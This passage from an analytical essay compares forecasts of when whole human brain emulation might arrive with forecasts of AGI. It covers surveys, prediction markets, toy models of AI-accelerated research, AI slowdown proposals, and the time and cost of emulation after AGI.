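The model is a bigger problem. In his longer guide, Schons writes that robust recordings of a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. A mouse emulation in the 2030s would therefore depend on inferring much of what neurons do from their structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative.

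Schons considered whether AI makes his dates too late, relying on judgement rather than calculation. He expects AI to speed up some steps extraordinarily, but doubts that the gains will multiply across a long chain of physical work.

The Allen Institute describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away" and emulation of a fly or fish as three to eight years away. Its article reports on the survey that Schons led and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote, so the article adds very little independent evidence.

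### What neuroscientists expect

The largest group of forecasters is much less optimistic. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the rest were listed on abstracts from a computational neuroscience conference. The median respondent expected emulation of a worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. The median estimate was about a 40% chance that anyone could ever build an emulation from a preserved brain's structure.

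These neuroscientists put a worm emulation more than ten years after the latest date in Schons's range for a fly, which has about 500 times as many neurons. The disagreement with Schons can't be only about how fast the technology will scale. It may be partly that the worm is unusually difficult for its size. The survey was about whether preserved brains retain memories, so respondents may have imagined a more demanding kind of emulation. They also answered before the main results on PATHFINDER and LICONN came out in 2025.

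Only about 8% of the people the survey reached responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to take part. Expertise in neuroscience also doesn't make someone good at predicting how AI will change the field. Still, this is the only forecast with hundreds of contributors, most of whom don't work on emulation.

In December 2025, a small play-money prediction market, *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed*, gave a 10% chance of success before 2040. Success requires a scan of at least 90% of a human brain's neurons, synapses and glia, and an upload that preserves memory and personality, so a generic emulation could arrive before 2040 without counting as a success.

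### Forecasts of AGI

In July 2026, the combined forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects many people's predictions, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The 2032 date is the better one to compare with emulation forecasts, because the test for "weakly general AI" is easier and is a poor guide to when AI could do nearly all human cognitive work.

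The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition in spring 2026. An AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. Together, the experts' two answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But the institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

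AI Futures, another forecasting group, tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. This trend supports early dates for AGI, but the date depends on how long a task an AGI must be able to complete.

| Forecast | Date | What counts as success | Basis, and treatment of AI assistance |
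|---|---|---|---|
| **Emulation** | | | |
| Singularity Summit workshop, 2011 | No date; brain-like AI probably first | Human emulation | Group discussion |
| Eth and colleagues, 2014 | By 2063 in the likeliest scenario | Human, with memories and skills | Scenarios; AI not a key uncertainty |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Median 2064, if ever | Human, in real time | Monte Carlo model; no AI assistance |
| McIntyre, 2023 | Possibly by 2028 | Human upload | Talk; AI central to the plan |
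| Dalrymple, 2023 | Possibly before 2040, with unlimited funding | Human upload | Engineering plan; AI fills in parameters |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, survey in 2024 | Median about 2125 | Human, perhaps with memories | 312 neuroscientists; no model of AI |
| Prediction market, 2025 | 10% before 2040 | Human, with memory and personality | Traders' judgement |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, optimistically | Generic human | Trends and interviews; AI considered but not modelled |
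| Allen Institute, 2026 | A few decades | Human emulation | Report on the survey Schons led |
| **AGI** | | | |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | "Weakly general AI" | About 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | "First general AI system" | About 1,900 forecasters |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts), if before 2100 | Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Panel survey |

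### Which pairs put emulation first

The next table combines five of the emulation dates with two of the AGI dates. It uses 2039 as the date for Dalrymple's plan and 2048 for Schons's forecast of the late 2040s. As before, "alongside" means within about two years.

| Emulation date | If AGI arrives in 2032 | If AGI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| McIntyre, 2028 | Before, by 4 years | Before, by 22 years |
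| Dalrymple, 2039 | Later, by 7 years | Before, by 11 years |
| Schons, 2048 | Later, by 16 years | Alongside |
| Sandberg, 2064 | Later, by 32 years | Later, by 14 years |
| Neuroscientists, 2125 | Later, by 93 years | Later, by 75 years |

Apart from McIntyre's date, which is already hard to believe, these forecasts put emulation before AGI only if Dalrymple's plan works and AGI takes until about 2050. By Schons's date, emulation would arrive at roughly the same time as AGI if AGI comes late.

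Even this comparison makes emulation look closer than it should, because McIntyre and Dalrymple were describing what might be possible and Schons was giving an optimistic estimate, whereas both AGI dates are medians. The only emulation medians in the table are Sandberg's and the neuroscientists', and both come after AGI in either column.

Medians don't show how likely emulation is to arrive before AGI, so probabilities are more useful here. The market forecast is a 10% chance of a human upload before 2040. On the institute's figures, the chance of no AGI by 2050 is about 60%, so the chance of none by 2040 must be at least 60%. If the two dates were independent, the chance of an upload before 2040 with no AGI by then would be 6–10%. On Metaculus's harder question, AGI is more likely than not by late 2032, which would put that chance below 5%. Using Sandberg's 2.4% instead of the market's 10%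 would put it below 2.4% on either AGI forecast. These figures exclude cases where both technologies arrive after 2040 with emulation first, which matter most to people who expect AGI very late.

### The two dates move together

The two dates are linked, though, because fast progress in AI would bring both forward. In most scenarios where someone emulates a human brain by 2040, AI has become extremely good at research, and in many of those AGI has probably already arrived.

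Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely:

| | Emulation by 2040 | No AGI by 2040 | Both, if independent within each world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | 18% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Slow AI progress | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Average | 10% | 50% | 1.8% |

In this example, the chance that emulation arrives by 2040 without AGI is 1.8%, not the 5% you would get by multiplying the averages of 10% and 50%. Pairing an optimist's emulation date with a sceptic's AGI date makes the same mistake, because the optimist may be counting on AI tools that the sceptic doesn't expect anyone to have.

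Anyone who predicts early emulation but late AGI therefore needs a reason to expect that gap. One possible reason is large gains from narrow tools such as neuron tracing, and another is a slowdown that affects AGI but not brain research. If AGI arrives early, it might finish an emulation soon afterwards. Sandberg's median of 2064 and the neuroscientists' 2125 would then be much too late, but AGI would still have come first.

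### What the forecasts can show

The table contains fewer independent opinions than it appears to. Sandberg co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, built the Monte Carlo model and co-chaired the 2023 workshop, where McIntyre, Dalrymple and Niccolò Zanichelli spoke. Zanichelli was lead author of the survey behind the estimates from Schons and the Allen Institute. People who think emulation is hopeless rarely estimate its date, and McIntyre's company has a commercial interest in preserved brains.

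The field's short track record is not encouraging. In 2011, Dalrymple expected to finish emulating the worm within two or three years, but he gave up the project in 2012. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. Schons says it produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected. Both forecasts were too early, even though they concerned animals with much simpler brains than ours, but two cases are too few to establish an error rate.

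For emulation to arrive first, it would have to come earlier than most current forecasts, or AGI would have to come later. The forecasts are too imprecise to distinguish a 2% chance of that from a 10% chance. Some of this uncertainty may shrink soon, because Schons's range for a fly emulation is 2029 to 2034. If a fly emulation passed demanding tests in that period, the neuroscientists' dates would look much too late. If no one came close, Schons's late-2040s date for humans would lose most of its support, since he made it conditional on success with a small brain.

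## What could change the order: AI tools, a slowdown, or AGI itself

For emulation to come first, researchers have to finish the remaining work before AGI arrives. The easiest way to see what this would take is to measure the work in years at today's pace. If W years of work remain and AGI is T years away, the condition is

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T ≥ W

where s₁ is the pace of research in the first year as a multiple of today's, s₂ is the pace in the second year, and so on. A year at three times today's pace gets three years of work done.

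Suppose, with invented numbers, that whole brain emulation needs 25 more years of work at today's pace and AGI is eight years away. To finish by the time AGI arrives, research would have to average 3.1 times today's pace. If the speed-up begins only after year 5, researchers will have three years to do the remaining 20 years of work, so they'll need to go 6.7 times as fast as today.

That is faster than either improved research cycle in the earlier example. Perfect software for interpreting and modelling sped up that cycle by a factor of 2.86, and quadrupling the number of microscopes as well raised this to a factor of five. The table applies these speed-ups from year 5 onwards.

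| Pace after year 5 | Work done when AGI arrives (year 8) | Shortfall | Emulation finished | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.86 times | 13.6 years | 11.4 years | Year 12 | Later |
| 5 times | 20 years | 5 years | Year 9 | Alongside |
| 6.7 times | 25 years | None | Year 8 | Alongside |
| 20 times | All 25 years | None | Year 6 | Before, just |

If emulation research moved at five times today's pace, a one-year delay to AGI would be enough for the two to arrive together. At 2.86 times today's pace, AGI would have to be delayed by four years. The estimated completion dates for emulation assume that AGI wouldn't help with the work once it exists, which is probably wrong.

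The result depends heavily on how much work remains, which nobody knows. The example's 25 years is close to Schons's optimistic forecast for a human emulation. If only 15 years of work remain, researchers would need to work 3.3 times as fast after year 5. If the neuroscientists' median of about 2125 reflects today's pace, researchers would need to work about 31 times as fast.

### Tools that also hasten AGI

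General-purpose AI helps emulation researchers, but AI companies use the same systems to build better AI.

If a better general model brought AGI forward from year 8 to year 7, emulation researchers would have two years of accelerated work before AGI instead of three. To get the same amount done, they would need to work at 7.5 times today's pace rather than five. If their pace rose by less than that, they would get less done before AGI despite working faster.

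Specialised tools mostly don't have this problem. An AI company has little use for a faster microscope, a quicker expansion gel or a dataset that pairs a fish's brain activity with its wiring. In the example, if better chemistry removed five years of work, it would close the gap at the fivefold pace without changing the date of AGI.

The main exception is research into how brains learn, which AI developers could copy. People who want emulation to come first therefore have a reason to fund physical work. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser similarly suggests starting sooner on the parts AI can't easily speed up. Neuron tracing will probably get cheaper whether or not an emulation project pays for it, but nobody else has much reason to develop a way to stain a whole human brain.

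### If nobody slows AI down

Without a slowdown, most of the help from AI is likely to come late. AI already helps with image analysis, but working out what a failed emulation lacks, or planning a factory for thousands of microscopes, may require AI close to AGI. Researchers would then have very little time to use it before AGI arrived. A commenter on the moonshot dialogue expects that, by the time anyone can run uploads, "something else will probably have used those same capabilities to outpace the uploads".

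In the example, if AGI arrives in five years, the speed-up never begins and 20 of the 25 years of work remain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and describes it as very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain by then.

A huge increase in funding could change this. The memo's author thinks that spending on the scale of AI research, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, would make emulation arrive meaningfully sooner, but doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before AGI. A smaller increase would take time to help, because the field is small and new laboratories need years to hire and train people. The author expects almost no benefit from an extra billion dollars if AGI is less than five years away.

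That seems too pessimistic about equipment, since a project can order microscopes faster than it can train neuroscientists. But researchers couldn't learn how synapses change over a day just by adding microscopes. On current evidence, emulation would have to be much easier than most experts think to arrive before AGI.

### If AGI slows down and the tools don't

A slowdown became a more serious possibility in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Under his plan, independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI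 development*). Training would continue throughout.

Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time making AI behave as intended. The delay would also give brain emulation researchers more time, though he wasn't thinking of emulation.

An extra year helps emulation researchers more if they are working faster. Two extra years add the equivalent of ten years of work at today's pace if they are working five times as fast as today, 5.7 years if they are working 2.86 times as fast, and two years if their pace hasn't changed. In the example, a two-year delay closes the gap at five times today's pace but covers only half of it at 2.86 times.

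An early slowdown could therefore help emulation much less than a late one. If companies held general AI near its current level for five years, both AGI and the speed-up in emulation research might arrive five years later, so researchers would gain five years at today's pace. In the fivefold case, that would just close the gap, but so would a one-year delay immediately before AGI.

Specialised tools could continue to improve during an early slowdown, but only if the rules allowed it. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation*, an admittedly speculative LessWrong post, led to an exchange about this. The post proposes simulating a brain's growth from the embryo instead of scanning an adult brain. Researchers would simulate proteins, use the results to model the structures inside cells, use those to model whole cells, and finally simulate enough cells to grow a brain. At each level, they would check the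 simulation against real data and train an AI model to imitate it with less computation. This method could produce only a generic human, because an embryo doesn't contain an existing person's memories.

The author doesn't expect this to be faster than building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and says it would need something like a long AI pause. A commenter objects that a general pause would also stop work on the kind of tool the plan needs, such as successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The author replies that most people who propose a pause want it to cover only general-purpose language models above some capability level.

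Under a rule like that, networks trained to trace neurons or predict molecules from images would probably remain legal. Amodei would presumably want them to, since he hopes AI will cure most major diseases. But the best systems for writing analysis programs and planning experiments are general-purpose models, which such a rule would hold back. Emulation researchers could keep the versions they already had, so their work would stop speeding up but wouldn't slow down.

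Longer pauses would help emulation more. Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a reply for the AI Futures Project, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) disagrees with Amodei's view that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal, and he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Ten extra years of emulation research at only twice today's pace would add 20 years of work at today's pace, most of what the example requires.

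But a stricter slowdown is more likely to restrict emulation too. A pause on all AI research could stop people from training new tracing networks. Limits on large computing clusters could prevent anyone from running a human emulation, which may need tens of thousands of processors. A government worried about powerful AI might not exempt a digital person. A commenter on the scanless proposal points out that such a person could copy and modify itself until it was very unlike a human.

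Political support for a slowdown is also uneven. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It also reports that OpenAI had paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks. The commentator Alberto reports in the newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

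A slowdown is the most plausible way for emulation to come first, but it would have to last a long time, exempt specialised AI tools, and coincide with much higher spending on emulation. Companies have so far committed to much less than this.

### If AGI builds the emulation

In the remaining scenario, AGI arrives first and finishes the job. The memo assumes that advanced AI would make tracing and proofreading almost free and would design much better experiments, which leaves the physical steps:

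| Step | What it involves | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons behave and change | Growing two to four batches of neurons, finding the rules and checking them | 3–12 |
| Mouse test | Scanning a mouse brain, running the emulation and comparing it with the animal's behaviour | 2–4 |
| Human scan | Preparing, imaging and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 |
| Total | | 7–20 |

These steps mostly have to happen in order, because researchers can't properly test a mouse emulation without a first version of the rules, and the human scan has to wait for a successful mouse test.

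The memo's very optimistic estimate of the delay is about six months, slightly less than the sum of its own steps, and its realistic estimate is more than 12 months. Its summary instead gives the delay as "several years". The step-by-step estimate is easier to check. If it is right, a human emulation would follow AGI within two years, which counts as arriving alongside it.

One problem with the estimate is that it counts from superintelligence rather than AGI. An AGI that only matched human experts would help enormously, since companies could run many copies of it, but it might not immediately solve problems those experts have failed to solve. If AI took three years to get from AGI to superintelligence and the hardest work had to wait until then, the delay after AGI would be between three and a half and nearly five years.

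The schedule also requires 64,000 microscopes to scan a human brain in three months, assuming the memo's optimistic imaging speed of 16,000 microscope-years per brain. They would cost $11–16 billion at the memo's prices. Factories now make a few hundred a year, and they would have five to 16 months to make the 64,000 while biologists worked on the earlier steps. At the speed the LICONN team measured, a three-month scan would need 3.6 million microscopes.

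One participant in the moonshot dialogue asks what a superintelligence's "manufacturing overhang" would be if it appeared today, meaning how long it would need to build the necessary equipment starting from current tools. Nobody gives a number. According to the memo, the microscopes are fairly simple to build and the supply of parts would be the main constraint. That may be true, but a new factory can easily take longer than five months to build, so manufacturing could delay the scan even if the biology went well.

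Testing could also take longer. Two to four months is enough to compare a mouse and its emulation on everyday behaviour, but not to find out whether they'd still behave alike after a year of learning. That test would take a full year even if the emulation ran faster than real time, because the live mouse can't. A careful team might also want to test monkeys before a human, a possibility acknowledged in the memo. If the delay were already 20 months, the top of the memo's range, four more months would make it two years.

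### Could superintelligence find a quicker way to scan?

If a superintelligence invented a much faster scanning method, the microscope problem might disappear. The memo's author doubts that a superintelligence could do this, but admits to not having tried very hard to work it out. The doubt arises because any method has to collect information from every synapse in the brain. Describing 170 trillion synapses at about 100 bits each takes 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or roughly two petabytes. Much of this information depends on a person's lifetime of experience, so no one could infer it from their genes or from other people's brains.

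The author suspects that no physical channel could carry this much data out of a living brain without damaging it. The difficulty is getting the signal out of deep tissue. Infrared and visible light scatter, MRI signals become too weak at small scales, and probes small enough to sit beside synapses would be needed by the trillions. Ordinary network cables could handle the amount of data, since collecting two petabytes over 30 days takes about 6.6 gigabits per second.

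Scanning a dead brain seems more promising. X-ray ptychography, a high-resolution X-ray method, doesn't require slicing the brain. But researchers have used it only on samples tens of micrometres across, and at current speeds a human brain would take millions of years. Researchers could also use viruses to give each living neuron its own DNA sequence, then read the connections with DNA sequencing machines. This avoids most of the imaging, but nobody has done it for a whole brain at the level of synapses, and it doesn't record where each synapse is or which molecules it contains.

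Sandberg is more willing to imagine new technology. In the dialogue, he describes a "disassembly chip" covered in sensors that would take tissue apart at the chip's surface and identify the proteins, sugars and nucleic acids as it went. He says it isn't feasible now and doubts whether the chip could be designed in advance. But the memo's argument doesn't rule it out, because the chip would destroy the brain and read only what it needed.

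Even if scanning a human brain took no time, the total in the table would fall only from 7–20 months to 5–16. Faster scanning would also shorten the mouse test. Under the most optimistic X-ray estimate, one beamline could scan a mouse brain in a few hours, which would let a team try several versions of its method in the time the memo allows for one or two. But the neurons for the first step would still need time to mature.

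Replacing those neurons with molecular simulations would save more time, if a superintelligence made the simulations cheap enough, but according to the memo, at least one batch of living neurons would probably still be needed to check the results. If one batch takes one to three months, measurement takes some additional time, the mouse test succeeds and the human scan is instant, an emulation might take four to eight months. That is about as short as the delay could get unless researchers skip the tests or grow neurons in some new way.

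### Whether anyone would still pay for it

An AGI that could build an emulation might have no reason to do so, and its owners might not either. At Foresight Institute's workshop, Jacob Cannell identified two motives for emulation, which are to continue living as an upload and to use uploads as workers. His condition that emulation must cost no more than AGI matters mainly for the second motive.

The memo estimates that running one emulation would take about 20,000 H100s, a type of processor that Nvidia released in 2022. The number comes mainly from memory:

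1. Each of 170 trillion synapses needs about 16 bytes, for a total of 2.7 petabytes.
2. Letting the synapses learn raises this to about 5 petabytes.
3. Storing many of the numbers less precisely reduces it to 3.5 petabytes.
4. Leaving out the weakest synapses reduces it to about 2 petabytes.
5. Each processor holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs roughly 20,000 of them.

At $2 per processor per hour, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The memo's range is $20,000–80,000 an hour. According to the memo, the emulation could run at up to five times real speed, so an hour of its work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on its speed. A skilled professional costs about $200 an hour, and AGI would probably cost less.

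These figures could be too low or too high. Nobody has shown that an emulation still works properly without its weakest synapses, and keeping them would double the cost. A commenter on the moonshot dialogue multiplied a series of guesses and got 1.2 million processors, about 60 times the memo's central estimate. But newer processors hold more memory, and prices should fall. If the cost of computing halved every two years, an emulation's work would become as cheap as a professional's in 11 to 15 years. AI would also get cheaper over that period, so the emulation still wouldn't be competitive.

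Developers could also train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. The memo cites an estimate that matching the brain's abilities takes hundreds of times less computation than simulating its biology. But the network would only simulate the person, and its beliefs and memories might drift from theirs over months.

The running cost makes emulations poor workers, but it matters much less for the first emulation. Running one for 1,000 hours would cost $40 million, which is small compared with the billions needed for the scan. A world with AGI might also be rich enough for governments or wealthy individuals to pay for the whole project out of curiosity. Dalrymple says in the dialogue that many people think a friendly superintelligence ought to be used to speed up uploading.

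If AGI is cheap, the reasons for brain emulation most likely to remain are those that require a particular human mind. People who want to avoid dying, or families who want a relative back, won't accept an AI as a substitute because it works better or costs less. Some people may also want to emulate a trusted person, in a form that can run for centuries, so that society can use that person's judgement when making very important decisions.

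But the wish to survive gives people little reason to hurry. A person can have their brain preserved when they die and wait for scanning to become cheap. If the brain has already been scanned, storing the two petabytes of data would cost about $22,000 at the disk prices used earlier. Unless preserved brains deteriorate, an emulation in 2100 is nearly as good for the person as one in 2040. The wish to survive makes it likely that someone will eventually build emulations, but it doesn't bring their arrival very close to AGI's.

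People who want emulations to help with AI safety are in more of a hurry, because an emulation that arrives after superintelligence may be too late. They also have more reasons to give up. The memo's author doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI, and warns that small errors in the model could leave the person "effectively drunk or insane". In the dialogue's comments, Dalrymple writes that he is no longer pursuing uploading. He expects that uploads made by any process he knows of would be unable to form memories, and he doesn't think uploads would save the world even if they could form memories.

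### What spending money early would achieve

Money spent before AGI could shorten the delay after it. The memo estimates how much $100 million would help, depending on when AGI arrives:

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation before then | The $100 million as a share of the total | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
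| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The best-case estimate is only about nine days because the author expects AI to redo most of the earlier work better and faster. Even a finished mouse connectome might be useless if the team hadn't recorded the right molecules.

Nine days could still affect the order if there were a temporary ban on going beyond AGI and people wanted an emulation before it collapsed. Suppose the ban has the same chance of collapsing each month, h, and an emulation takes 12 months to build. The chance that finishing Δ months earlier makes the difference is approximately

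h × Δ × e^(−12h)

This chance is highest when h is 1/12, which means the ban lasts 12 months on average. With Δ = 0.3, the chance is then about 0.9%. A much stronger ban would last long enough anyway, and a much weaker one would collapse too soon. Since the ban is unlikely to have exactly this strength, the paper uses 0.3% instead.

The rest of the estimate depends on the number of months saved by the whole field, which is a guess. That guess relies on the memo's assumption that early experiments can't do much to shorten the work on how neurons change. But people can already grow and measure neurons, and $100 million would pay for about a million measurements. If these made just one three-month batch unnecessary, the money would save ten times as much time as the memo estimates, and the chance of finishing before the ban collapses could reach about 8%.

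The estimate would also be too low if early work revealed a missing molecular label, preventing a failed mouse test. If AGI takes 20 years or more, human researchers might finish much of the work on emulation before AGI arrives. The money would then help emulation come first. The memo's table leaves out this effect because it covers only the time after AGI.

Long experiments on living animals might be the best use of early funding. A laboratory could follow how mice learn and forget over two years, then preserve their brains and store the recordings. A superintelligence that arrived later could use them immediately to test its emulations. If nobody had done the experiment, it would need two years to collect the same data.
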